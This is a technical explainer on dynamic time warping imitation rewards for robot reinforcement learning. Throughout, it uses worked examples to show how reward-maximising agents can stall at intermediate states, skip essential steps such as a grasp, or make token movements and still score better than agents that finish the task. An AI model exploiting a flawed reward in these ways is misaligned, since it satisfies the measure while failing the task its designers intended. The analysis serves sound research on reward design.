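# Stalling, skipping and reordering under dynamic time warping imitation rewards

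## How a DTW imitation reward is computed

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is an algorithm that measures how similar two sequences are when they may run at different speeds. It stretches or compresses time to align the sequences as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. In imitation learning, a program can use DTW to compare a recording of an agent's behaviour with a video of someone doing the task, and give the agent a higher reward when the total difference is smaller.

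DTW comes from speech recognition. In *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, Sakoe and Chiba (1978) addressed the problem that speaking rate varies unevenly within a word, so rescaling a whole recording by one factor does not remove the variation. Their program warped an unknown word against each stored reference word and chose the reference with the smallest remaining distance. The recording was fixed before the program measured it, whereas training changes a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour to reduce the distance, so the agent can exploit any freedom in timing that DTW allows.

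This section uses the setting studied in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A designer has one video of the task, N frames long. The video doesn't record the demonstrator's actions, so the designer cannot use behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy the expert's action in each situation. No one has written a reward for the task either. The agent acts for T steps, a camera takes one frame per step, and the reward has to come from comparing the agent's frames with the video's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of these rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ below 1. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) describes such proxy rewards as one prevalent approach when expert actions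 are missing. Only the reward is limited to frames. In the experiments of Huey and colleagues, the policy received the simulator's true state.

### From frames to a cost matrix

A vision model first turns every frame into a list of numbers, its features. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, used ResNet50, a pretrained image network whose weights they left fixed, and took the cosine distance between two feature vectors:

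d(t,j) = 1 − cos( f(agent frame t), f(demonstration frame j) )

The distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Huey and colleagues used the same encoder and distance for Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They also averaged each distance over three consecutive pairs (t with j, t+1 with j+1, t+2 with j+2), which reduces noise from single frames. For a simulated humanoid, off-the-shelf features were so noisy that training failed under every matching method they tried, so they instead trained a network to predict the humanoid's joint positions from an image and measured the Euclidean distance between predictions.

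These distances form the cost matrix, which has T rows and N columns. The humanoid demonstrations had 10 frames and an episode could last 120 steps, so a full episode gave 1,200 distances. The alignment uses only this matrix, so details that the vision model misses cannot affect it. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a robot must put a brown block into a hole. The block was close in colour to the table, and the trained arm moved to the target position without grasping the block. Their reward used a different matching method, but the fault lay in the features, and DTW would have received the same cost matrix.

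### The cheapest alignment

An alignment is a path through the cost matrix, from one corner to the other, that pairs agent frames with demonstration frames. A standard alignment obeys three rules:

- Both ends pair up: the first agent frame with the first demonstration frame, and the last with the last.
- Time never runs backwards. Once the path has reached demonstration frame 5, no later agent frame can pair with frame 4.
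- Every frame on either side pairs with at least one frame on the other.

Sakoe and Chiba call these the boundary, monotonic and continuity conditions. They also add a window and a slope constraint, which limit how far the path may warp time. Huey and colleagues mention only the boundary and monotonic conditions when they define DTW. Continuity has to hold too, since without it the optimal alignment would consist of only the two corner cells and leave out every other frame.

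The number of possible paths grows very fast with the length of the sequences, but a program need not try them all. Let D(t,j) be the cost of the cheapest path from the first pair to the pair (t,j). The path can have entered that cell from only three places, which gives the recursion:

D(t,j) = d(t,j) + min{ D(t−1,j), D(t,j−1), D(t−1,j−1) }

*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) gives the recurrence with starting values of D(0,0) = 0 and infinity everywhere else in row 0 and column 0, which force every path to begin at the first pair. A step from (t−1,j) pairs one more agent frame with the same demonstration frame, as when the agent is slow. A step from (t,j−1) pairs the same agent frame with the next demonstration frame as well, as when the agent is fast. The diagonal step moves both forward by one frame.

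A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the demonstration has three frames: a robot hand in front of a drawer, the hand on the handle, the drawer open. The agent approaches slowly. Its first three frames show the hand getting nearer, and between the third and the fourth it takes the handle and opens the drawer. With invented distances, the cost matrix is:

| Agent frame | 1: hand in front | 2: hand on handle | 3: drawer open |
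|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The program fills in D row by row. For the cell (3,2), the three possible predecessors are D(2,2) = 0.4, D(3,1) = 0.3 and D(2,1) = 0.1. The smallest is 0.1, so D(3,2) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The whole table comes out as:

| D(t,j) | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
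| t = 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| t = 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| t = 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The bottom right cell holds the smallest total distance of any complete alignment, 0.5. To find the alignment itself, the program backtracks from (4,3), stepping each time to the predecessor that supplied the minimum, until it reaches (1,1). Here the route is (4,3), (3,2), (2,1), (1,1). Agent frames 1 and 2 pair with the hand in front of the drawer, frame 3 with the hand on the handle, and frame 4 with the open drawer. *TSD* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recursion and backtracking to line up robot demonstrations that people recorded at different speeds.

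One number for a whole episode gives the agent little to learn from, so the last step divides the cost among the agent's frames. Each frame's reward is minus the sum of its distances to the demonstration frames that the alignment pairs with it:

r(t) = − Σ d(t,j), summed over the frames j that pair with t

In the example, the four rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, which add up to −0.5. In general, the rewards of an episode add up to −D(T,N). The agent, however, maximises a discounted sum. Huey and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9 on Meta-World, so a penalty ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The discounted sum therefore depends on which frame each distance is assigned to, as well as on the total distance.

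Published versions of DTW distribute these penalties differently. The form that Sakoe and Chiba recommend counts the distance twice on a diagonal step and divides the total by T + N. The plain recursion counts every cell once, which favours diagonal steps because they cross the table in fewer cells. Under the 1978 weights, the path with the lowest total in the drawer example changes. Agent frame 3 now pairs with both the first and second demonstration frames, and its unweighted reward would fall from −0.3 to −0.5 even though the agent's behaviour is the same. A designer who takes DTW from a software library should check which version it uses.

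The rule about the ends varies as well. In *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978) objected that the original algorithm assumed recordings start and stop in exact synchrony, which speech recordings rarely do. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) drops the rule when comparing a robot's motion with a demonstration. It fills row 0 of the table with zeros instead of infinities and takes the smallest value in the last row as the result. The path can then begin and end at any point along one of the two sequences. This is reasonable for an evaluation score, which is how the paper uses it. If a reward left the ends of the demonstration free, the agent could match a fragment from the middle without being penalized for omitting the rest.

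### Why a designer would warp time

The simplest alternative to DTW compares frames at equal time indices, which penalizes a correct agent for being late. For example, a demonstration might have four frames (in front, on handle, open, open), and an agent might complete the same task one step late (in front, in front, on handle, open). If neighbouring stages are 0.5 apart, the penalty under equal-index comparison is 0.5 for each of the second and third frames, while the penalty under DTW is zero.

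Such differences in speed or pauses, called temporal misalignment, are common in robotics. A demonstrator may hesitate before picking up a tool, or have an arm that moves faster than the agent's. The humanoid demonstrations of Huey and colleagues were ten poses interpolated between a start and a goal, and the simulated body is too unstable to move through them at that pace. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) rejects direct distance as a measure because the robot may likewise be unable to match the timing of the reference. A similar problem arises in supervised training, where *SURE* (2026) replaces frame-by-frame comparison of predicted and demonstrated actions with soft-DTW, a smooth version of DTW, because comparing frame by frame penalises small timing shifts within the same behaviour.

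The penalty can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot that has fallen behind a target moving on a fixed clock, perhaps after a push. The measured error is then artificially large, and the controller may skip part of the motion to catch up. Their controller uses DTW to pick a target that matches how far the robot has got.

Another way to avoid penalizing lateness is to ignore the order of frames. Optimal transport, the method behind several recent video rewards, weights all frames in each sequence equally and finds the matching between the two sets with the smallest total distance. Fu and colleagues show the problem with a minimal example in which the demonstration stays in state A for two frames and then moves to B. An agent that goes from A to B and back to A has visited the same states for the same number of frames, so the total distance is zero and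 its reward is perfect. DTW must pair the agent's last frame, A, with the demonstration's last frame, B, so the distance between them lowers the reward. In a small grid world, Huey and colleagues constructed a path that visits the demonstrated cells in reverse. Optimal transport rewards this path as highly as the correct one, while DTW rewards it less.

One compromise is to let a frame pair only with frames at roughly the same time index. Fu and colleagues added such a restriction to optimal transport, then tested it with demonstrations they sped up by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. Success rates fell as the difference in speed grew. DTW appeals to designers because it preserves the order of frames without assuming anything about the pace.

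### A reward that waits for the end of the episode

The drawback of this flexibility is that, during learning, what happens late in an episode can change the reward for something the agent did early. Backtracking starts from the last pair, so the program cannot fix the reward of any frame until the episode is over.

Changing the end of the drawer example shows this. The first three frames stay the same, but in the fourth the hand has only reached the handle and the drawer is still shut. The last row of the cost matrix becomes 0.5, 0.0, 0.5. The optimal alignment is now (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (4,2), (4,3), with a total cost of 0.8. It pairs agent frame 3 with the hand in front of the drawer, and frame 4 with both the hand at the handle and the open drawer. The rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. Their total is lower than before, as it should be, but frame 3 gets a higher reward than in the successful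 episode (−0.2 instead of −0.3), even though its image and history are the same.

The training program records a complete episode, computes the alignment and writes the rewards into the stored transitions before updating the policy. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Fu and colleagues point out that optimal transport rewards break this assumption, since two episodes can share their opening moves and still receive different rewards for them, and they warn that this can make learning less stable. The same argument applies to DTW, because its pairings also depend on the entire trajectory.

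Huey and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding the current time step, as a percentage of the episode's length, to the agent's observations. They report that this let the agent estimate future reward reasonably well, and call it an empirical trick. It can only be a partial remedy, because two agents in the same state at the same time step may have reached it by different routes, and the alignment can assign them different rewards from then on.

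Some methods provide a signal earlier. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) sets the penalty at step t to the smallest value in row t of the cumulative table, which needs no later frames, and mixes it with a separate reward for touching a target. Applied to the drawer, the first three penalties would be 0, 0.1 and 0.3 whatever came next. The fourth would be 0.5 for the agent that opened the drawer and only 0.3 for the one that stopped at the handle, because a row's smallest value need not lie in the column of the last demonstration frame. The early signal therefore drops the rule that both ends must pair, which removes the incentive to finish. *ReGIL* (2026) aligns only a short stretch of recent observations with part of the demonstration while the episode is still running. This limits how much history the comparison depends on, but leaves out whatever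 happened before that stretch.

In the standard form, an agent receives one penalty per frame after the episode ends, based on the allowed alignment with the lowest total penalty. Its behaviour can depart from the demonstration in several ways and still have an alignment with a low penalty. Stalling means staying at a state that matches some demonstration frame instead of moving on. Skipping means leaving out part of the demonstrated behaviour while reaching what comes after it. Reordering means reaching the demonstrated states in a different order.

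## When stalling pays more than finishing

A standard alignment uses every agent frame and every demonstration frame, but any number of agent frames can share one demonstration frame. Huey and colleagues show the effect of this with a counterexample (3.2 in their paper) set in a small grid world, where the distance between two states is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between them. One agent makes steady progress through all the demonstrated states and another gets stuck at the second, but both receive the same DTW reward.

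While the stuck agent stands still, each new frame pairs with the second demonstration frame at a distance of zero, so waiting adds no penalty. Its last frame must pair with the last demonstration frame, and the alignment must include any demonstration frames in between, but each unreached frame adds a penalty only once, at the end. The agent that finishes avoids these penalties. If the two agents still tie, the finishing agent must have accumulated the same total penalty on the way, in cells that match no demonstrated state exactly.

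People who use DTW in other fields have long complained about pairings of many frames with one. *A General Optimization Framework for Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) describes these pairings, called singularities, as a longstanding problem. *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind* (2021) cites work on them from 2001, but argues that the best alignment of two solar wind recordings needs them. Imitation also needs them when the agent is slow, as in the drawer example. A rule against sharing frames would stop the stalling agent but also penalise the slow one.

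Huey and colleagues describe the stuck path as a local minimum that could cause agents to stall at earlier stages. A local minimum is a behaviour with a lower cost than similar behaviours, although a less similar one has a lower cost still. In some tasks the problem is worse, because stalling can have a lower total cost than finishing.

### An example on a line

The following example is derived from the definition of the DTW reward and is not a reported finding. An agent starts at position 0 on a line of numbered cells, moves at most one cell per step and has 11 frames, just enough to reach position 10. The demonstration has three frames, at positions 0, 5 and 10. The distance between two frames is the absolute difference between their positions.

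Suppose the agent walks straight to 10. Its frames at 0, 5 and 10 match the demonstration, but the other eight don't. Positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 2 and 1 away from the nearest demonstrated position, which adds up to 6. Positions 6 to 9 add another 6, so the total distance is 12.

Now suppose the agent walks to 5 and stays there. The first half of the walk adds 6 to the total distance, as before. Waiting adds nothing until the last frame, which has to pair with position 10 at a distance of 5. The total is 11, so the agent scores better by stopping halfway than by completing the task. It can do even better by waiting at 5 and stepping to 6 on the last frame, which reduces the final distance to 4.

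| Behaviour | Cost before the last frame | Cost at the last frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Walk to 5 and stop | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Wait at 5, step to 6 on the last frame | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Never move | 0 | 15 | 15 |

No route has a total cost below 10. Ending at 7 also gives 10, and every other end point gives at least 11. A learning algorithm that searched perfectly and minimised this total would therefore choose a behaviour that never reaches the goal.

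The agent that never moves does worst here because its last frame is matched to two demonstration frames it never reached, at distances 5 and 10. (Matching the second-last agent frame to position 5 gives the same total.) So the result depends on how much of the demonstration is left when the agent stops.

### When stopping costs less

The example generalises to a simple rule. Let s be the spacing between neighbouring demonstration frames, measured in agent steps, and let m be the number of demonstration frames the agent has not reached. If it stops on a demonstrated position, the unreached frames lie at distances s, 2s and so on up to ms. Together they cost:

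stopping: s · m(m+1)/2

If the agent walks on instead, it crosses m gaps. In each gap the distance to the nearest demonstrated position rises from 1 to about s/2 and falls back to 1. These distances add up to s²/4, rounded down to a whole number, so:

walking on: m · floor(s²/4)

For even s, dividing both sides by m·s/2 shows that stopping has a lower DTW cost than finishing when s exceeds 2(m+1). The rounding doesn't change this threshold for odd s. The smallest spacing at which stopping has the lower cost is therefore 5 with one frame left, 7 with two and 9 with three.

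The penalty for stopping grows with the square of the number of unreached frames, while the penalty for walking on grows with the square of the spacing. The risk of stalling is therefore greatest when a demonstration has few, widely spaced frames. If neighbouring demonstration frames are one agent step apart, walking on incurs no penalty and stopping always gives a lower total reward.

Wide spacing is realistic. To create temporal misalignment on Meta-World, Huey and colleagues kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. An agent moving at the original speed would need about five to ten steps for each sped-up frame. On the line, stopping yields more reward than finishing with one frame left at a spacing of 5, and with up to three left at a spacing of 10.

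Distances between camera images differ from distances along a line in two ways that make stalling more attractive than the rule suggests. First, they level off. A cosine distance can never exceed 2, so a frame from much later in the task may be hardly farther from the current frame than one from the next stage. Suppose the line example capped every distance at 5. The walking agent's total distance would still be 12, since none of its distances exceeds 2. The total for the agent that never moves would fall from 15 to 5 + 5 = 10, so it would score better than the agent that finishes. More generally, if no distance exceeds a cap c, stopping adds at most m·c to the total. Stopping then scores better than finishing whenever the distances across a single gap add up to more than c, however much of the task is left.

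The other difference is that a real agent seldom matches any frame exactly. In the Meta-World experiments of Fu and colleagues, the goal position changes from episode to episode, so an agent that succeeds may end with its arm in a different place from the demonstrator's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an agent finishes early and holds its final position for 100 frames at a distance of 0.02 per frame, for a total of 2. Another agent stalls for the same 100 frames at a distance of 0.01 per frame, for a total of 1, plus 0.7 for the frames it never reached. If their distances before that were about equal, the stalling agent has the lower total by 0.3 and so gets the higher reward. In general, a small difference in how well two poses match adds up over every frame the agent spends there, while the penalty for unreached frames doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

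### What discounting does to the final charge

The totals so far ignore discounting. Discounting gives the reward at step i a weight of γ^(i−1), as *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* points out. This favours stalling under a DTW reward, because the penalty for unreached frames falls on the last agent frames, which have the smallest weights.

The next table applies γ = 0.9 to the line example. Like the totals, the discounted costs are derived rather than reported.

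| Behaviour | Total cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to 10 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Walk to 5 and stop | 11 | 6.4 |
| Wait at 5, step to 6 on the last frame | 10 | 6.0 |
| Never move | 15 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
| Wait at 0, take three steps at the end | 11 | 4.0 |

The agent that never moves has the worst total cost, but its discounted cost is lower than that of the three behaviours above it. Its cost of 15 falls on the last frame, where the weight is only 0.35. The discounted cost ranges from 5.2 to 5.4 because of tie-breaking. If the cost for position 5 falls on the second-last agent frame instead, it is counted one step earlier, at a slightly higher weight. Two correct DTW implementations can therefore give the same behaviour different discounted rewards.

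The last row shows delay, a more typical effect of discounting. This agent stays at 0 for eight frames and starts moving when the end is close enough to matter, which is too late to get past position 3.

Even in such a short episode, a moderate change in γ reverses the ranking. Finishing incurs a smaller discounted penalty than never moving at γ = 0.96, but a larger one at γ = 0.95. Discounting has a much stronger effect in longer episodes. Huey and colleagues used γ = 0.9 on Meta-World with episodes of 125 or 175 steps. In a 125-step episode, the last step has about 0.000002 times the weight of the first. If an agent stayed at its starting pose and left 100 demonstration frames unreached, each at a distance of 1, the discounted penalty for those frames would be about 0.0002. A single imperfect match of 0.01 on the eleventh frame would add about 0.0035, roughly sixteen times as much. With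 these settings, the rule that both ends must pair has almost no effect on the return computed from the start of the episode.

The humanoid tasks ran for 120 steps with γ = 0.99, so the last step has about 30% of the weight of the first. Discounting is a much weaker explanation for any stalling there.

However, training code doesn't always discount from the first step. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) examines a version of the policy gradient, the quantity that some algorithms use to update a policy, without the outer factor γ^t, which would give updates from late steps less weight. Without this factor, the agent does learn from what happens near the end, but each action is still judged by future rewards that shrink with every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, the final charge has a weight of 0.35 ten steps before the end and only 0.005 fifty steps before. If finishing takes fifty steps,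 the agent has little reason to start while there is still time.

### The cost of raising γ

Raising γ is the obvious remedy, but a lower γ can help an agent learn the early steps of a task. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, an agent had to pick up a basketball and carry it to a basket, with a reward based on optimal transport. At the default γ of 0.99, the agent usually swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper along the demonstrated path, because rewards for later steps drew it away from learning to grasp. A lower γ gives those rewards less weight, but the paper warns that too low a value makes the agent shortsighted and worsens its behaviour late in the episode.

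Fu and colleagues ran the same optimal transport reward with γ at 0.99 and at 0.9. The lower value raised the success rate on Basketball from 0% to 76.6% and on Stick-push from 0% to 48.8%, but reduced it on Window-open from 54.0% to 22.4% and on Hand-insert from 29.0% to 11.2%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41.5 points on Stick-push at the lower value. The experiments show that γ can determine whether an agent learns a task at all, so a designer using DTW can't choose it only to preserve the final penalty. They don't measure stalling under DTW, though, because optimal transport spreads its matching evenly over the agent's frames and doesn't build up a penalty at the end.

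Automatic discount scheduling tries to get both benefits by starting with a low γ and raising it as the agent progresses. A program estimates k, the number of steps for which the agent can follow the demonstrations, and sets γ to 0.2^(1/k). To estimate k, it finds the closest demonstration frame for each agent frame and measures the longest strictly rising sequence among their indices. The paper tested the schedule with optimal transport and with an adversarial reward, but not with DTW.

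Combined with DTW, the schedule could make a stall persist. A stalled agent keeps matching the same demonstration frame, so the rising sequence stops growing and k stops increasing. If that happened at k = 20 in a 125-step episode, γ would stay near 0.92 and the last step would have a weight of about 0.00005. The final penalty would matter only after the agent had made the progress that the penalty was meant to encourage. The schedule also needs at least two expert demonstrations, because k may rise only if the agent's match compares well enough with the match between two different demonstrations. This is an obstacle for a designer with one video.

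### Can exploration or a task reward fix it?

Better exploration can escape the local optima that some distance-based rewards create, and a defender of DTW rewards could argue that stalling is only a local optimum of this kind. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) studies rewards that measure how far an agent is from a goal. Such a reward can trap an agent, for instance behind an obstacle where every way out first leads away from the goal, but the goal is still the state with the highest reward. The paper's method runs pairs of attempts and uses the end point of the one that got closer to the goal as an estimate of where the trap is. It then rewards distance from that point as well as closeness to the goal, which pushes the agent out of the trap.

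A DTW reward doesn't guarantee that finishing scores highest. The reply works only if a completed episode has a lower discounted cost than every stall the agent can reach, given the training γ and episode length. On the line, finishing has a higher discounted cost than stalling, so more exploration would help the agent find the stall sooner.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a case in which staying at an intermediate state is optimal under a faulty reward. In their three-state example, an agent only rarely leaves a common state. When it does, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to the common state. If the designer instead gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal, an agent maximising its average reward over time does best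 by staying there forever, since moving on means a long wait in the common state. This is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment prone to this. The first is that the agent can't often visit some high-reward states. The second is that some intermediate states are useful and easy to stay in but have low reward under the true objective. A DTW reward for a manipulation task usually has only the second property. The agent can hold a drawer handle indefinitely, but it can also leave the drawer open and collect a near-zero penalty on every remaining frame. Stalling scores higher here because the agent collects a larger penalty while moving from one state to the other, or because the final state matches the demonstration less well. If the final state is hard to hold, as an unstable humanoid pose may be, the first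 property is also present and the incentive to stall is stronger.

Even if finishing scores highest, the agent can learn this only if exploration produces episodes good enough to earn more than stalling. In the basketball experiment, the agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring. Those episodes earned more in the early steps than sweeping the ball away did, but much less later, because the agent dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket. The agent therefore learned to avoid lifting and rarely tried it again. An agent can stay stuck in a stall for the same reason, if its first attempts at the next stage match the demonstration less well than standing still does.

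The defender's other option is to add a task reward for success, which can change the optimal behaviour if it is large enough. On the line without discounting, a bonus for reaching 10 has to exceed 2, the gap between finishing and the best alternative. At γ = 0.9, the bonus is weighted by 0.35 and has to exceed about 9.6 to beat waiting and taking three steps at the end. The required bonus grows quickly with the time needed to finish. The balance also depends on how the designer scales the imitation term. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* subtracts α times the DTW term from the target-touching reward, so a larger α makes it easier for imitation to outweigh the task.

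A task reward also has no effect until the agent succeeds at least once. Fu and colleagues trained agents with only a reward of 1 for success. The agents did well on two of nine tasks, Door-lock and Window-open, with success rates of about 86%. On four others, including Basketball and Door-open, they never succeeded, mainly because they failed to collect a first successful episode. Adding a dense reward should help, and *TimeRewarder* (2025) adds one learned from videos to the environment's success signal. But a dense reward that favours stalling leads the agent away from the episodes in which it would discover the task reward. Adding a task reward is most dependable when the agent already succeeds some of the time. It isn't possible in the setting of Huey and colleagues, where the designer has only a video.

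*Dejavu* (2025) offers some evidence from a favourable case, in which the agent starts with a pretrained robot policy that can already do the tasks and is rewarded for completing them. The reward also includes visual similarity to successful past experience. This similarity reward isn't DTW, but it has a related weakness, because the agent can find a pose that looks right and vibrate in place. When the researchers removed the terms that penalise idling, success stayed about the same but episodes became noticeably longer, so idling mostly slowed the agent down.

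## What skipping and reordering cost the agent

Unlike a stalled agent, an agent that skips can reach the end of the demonstration, as when a robot arm travels to the delivery point without having picked up the block. Standard DTW charges for the omission, because every demonstration frame needs a partner, even one that shows a state the agent never reached. (Some variants let frames go unpaired, among them the version that *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* uses for evaluation.)

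The charge deters the agent only if it is large enough, and nothing in the calculation separates an essential step from an incidental one.

### The price of a skipped segment

When an agent jumps over a segment, each missing demonstration frame can pair with the last agent frame before the gap or the first one after it. If the segment has k frames, and their average distance from these partners is δ, then the omission adds at most:

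skipping: k · δ

*Dynamic Time Warping* (Mueller, 2007) shows the effect of k with an example that has three states, where the distance is 0 between identical states and 1 between different ones. One sequence passes through all three states, and a second does the same but stays in the second state for two frames. The DTW distance between these two sequences is zero. A third sequence, which skips the second state, is at distance 1 from the first sequence and 2 from the second. A demonstrator who pauses over a step for an extra frame therefore doubles the penalty for skipping it, and hurrying through a step lowers the penalty.

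The sped-up videos of Huey and colleagues have this second property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step takes 20 frames and each frame is 0.05 away from anything the agent reaches. The penalty for omitting the step is then 1.0. If the designer speeds up that part of the video five to ten times, the penalty falls to between 0.1 and 0.2.

Speeding up a segment also makes it more expensive to do properly, because the agent passes through states that the video no longer shows. Imagine a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, with a switch at the end of a side passage, three cells away from cell 5. The task is to walk down the corridor, touch the switch and go on to cell 10. The agent moves one cell per step and has 17 frames, exactly enough. The demonstration shows every cell of the corridor, and the distance between frames is the number of moves between cells. These costs follow from the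 definition of DTW and are not reported results:

| Behaviour | Side trip shown cell by cell | Side trip shown as one frame, at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the switch | 0 | 4 |
| Walks past the passage | 9 | 3 |
| Takes one step into the passage and turns back | 4 | 2 |

With the full recording, the agent that touches the switch gets a perfect score. When the video jumps straight to the switch and back, moving at only three times the agent's speed, the same behaviour scores worst of the three, and a token step in the right direction scores best.

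Missing the last frame of a demonstration can bring just as small a penalty. *See to Touch* (2023), which uses optimal transport to reward a robot for following a video, considers a trajectory that repeats the first observation and then runs one frame late, so it never reaches the final one. Optimal transport penalises this only lightly, since adjacent observations match well. Under DTW, the agent's last frame pairs with the last two demonstration frames, and the total penalty is the distance between those two. That penalty is reasonable for running one frame late, but if a latch closes only in the final frame, the agent receives no further penalty for failing to close it.

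### Steps that hardly change the picture

The other factor, δ, depends on the vision model. A grasp may decide whether the task succeeds while changing only a few pixels around the gripper. Fu and colleagues show several failed episodes in which the arm moved much as the expert's did but failed to grab the handle in Door-open, touch the knob in Door-unlock or pick up the block in Push. Huey and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Push to its small target object, which makes the distances noisy. When their own agents followed the general motion but failed to line the gripper up with the object, they suspected the cause was a frame distance that responds more to the arm than to details.

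None of these agents trained on a DTW reward, but DTW would use the same cost matrix.

A missed grasp can also be penalized after the grasp itself. If the block should be in the gripper for the rest of the video, every later frame differs slightly from the demonstration. This added penalty grows with the time spent carrying, so it can exceed the penalty for the grasp, provided that the vision model registers the block. In the basketball experiment described earlier, the mismatch from an empty gripper was too small to stop the agent.

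### When leaving a step out pays

An agent that maximises its reward skips a segment when the penalty for skipping it is smaller than the reward it expects to lose by attempting it. This expected loss includes the reward lost in failed attempts, which can be large while the agent is still unskilled.

In this example, the demonstration has 5 frames of grasping a block and 40 frames of carrying it, and the agent has 40 steps left after the grasp. The distances below are invented. The last column applies a discount factor of 0.9, counted from the grasp.

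| Behaviour | Cost of the grasp segment | Cost afterwards | Total | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the grasp, moves on empty | 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Grasps and carries the block | 0.1 | 40 × 0.0025 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Tries, fails and stays by the block | 0.1 | 40 × 0.05 = 2.0, all on the last frame | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| Closes the gripper beside the block, moves on empty | 0.1 | 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

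Without discounting, success is the best outcome. But an agent that gets stuck whenever it fails has an expected cost of 0.2p + 2.1(1 − p), where p is its probability of success. This is lower than the 0.7 cost of skipping only when p exceeds about 74%. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore does better by skipping, but then it gets no practice at the part it skips.

In the last row, an agent that makes the grasping movement and carries on, even without picking anything up, receives a smaller penalty than one that skips the grasp outright. Its total penalty is only 0.3 higher than a successful agent's, spread over 40 frames. If the block barely affects the vision model's output, that difference disappears, and the reward gives the agent no reason to learn the grasp. The failures that Fu and colleagues show look like this case.

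A designer could increase the penalty for skipping by repeating the grasp frames in the video. Showing each one four times would raise the first penalty from 0.3 to 1.2. But this would also multiply the small mismatches of agents that attempt the grasp, and it would do nothing about an empty gripper later on.

Discounting reverses which choice is better. At γ = 0.9, even certain failure carries a smaller penalty (0.13) than skipping (0.39), because the penalty for the unreached frames arrives 40 steps later with a weight of about 0.015. The agent therefore has good reason to attempt the grasp but almost none to go on to deliver the block, since success is better than getting stuck by less than 0.01. Lowering γ discourages skipping by reducing the penalty for failure, but this also encourages stalling.

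A comparison in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* suggests that real agents face this choice. When the target was only the first part of the basketball demonstration, the agent quickly learned to reach for the ball and grasp it. It did not when the same method used the whole demonstration. The agent could therefore learn the grasp, but the rewards for later steps discouraged it. The underlying property, which the paper calls progress dependency, is that an agent must acquire earlier behaviours before it can make real progress on later ones. The paper notes that a hand-written reward usually avoids the problem, for example by rewarding only states where the gripper holds the ball.

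That experiment used optimal transport, which distributes penalties differently from dynamic time warping. But both methods must match every demonstration frame with something, so skipping a step incurs a finite penalty that an agent can trade off against the risk of attempting it.

### The price of the wrong order

Reordering is easiest to study with a demonstration of four distinct states, A, B, C and D, with one frame each. The distance is 0 between frames of the same state and 1 otherwise. The optimal transport column sums the distances with each frame given a weight of 1, so that the two columns are comparable.

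| Agent's frames | What happened | DTW cost | Optimal transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, C, D | B omitted | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, A, D | B and C omitted | 2 | 2 |
| A, C, B, D | B and C swapped | 2 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | Reversed | 4 | 0 |

Optimal transport ignores order, so it does not penalise any permutation. DTW penalises the wrong order because, in the swapped sequence, an alignment that pairs C with C cannot also pair B with B without going back in time.

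The same column shows that omitting a step can bring a smaller penalty than doing it late. The agent that never does B gets a penalty of 1, while the agent that does B after C gets a penalty of 2, because it is penalized once for missing B at the right time and again for doing B at the wrong time. The gap grows with longer steps. If the alignment keeps C matched with C, the penalty for a late step equals the penalty for omitting it plus a further penalty for every frame the agent spends on it. Doing both middle steps in the wrong order is penalized as much as doing neither.

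Huey and colleagues propose two requirements for a reward in tasks of this kind. An agent should score higher for completing the subgoals in the right order than in the wrong order, and higher for completing more of them. DTW meets the first requirement in this example. It fails the second if late steps count as completed, because the swapped sequence reaches all four states and scores below one that reaches three. If only states reached in order count, both sequences have three, yet one gets twice the reward of the other.

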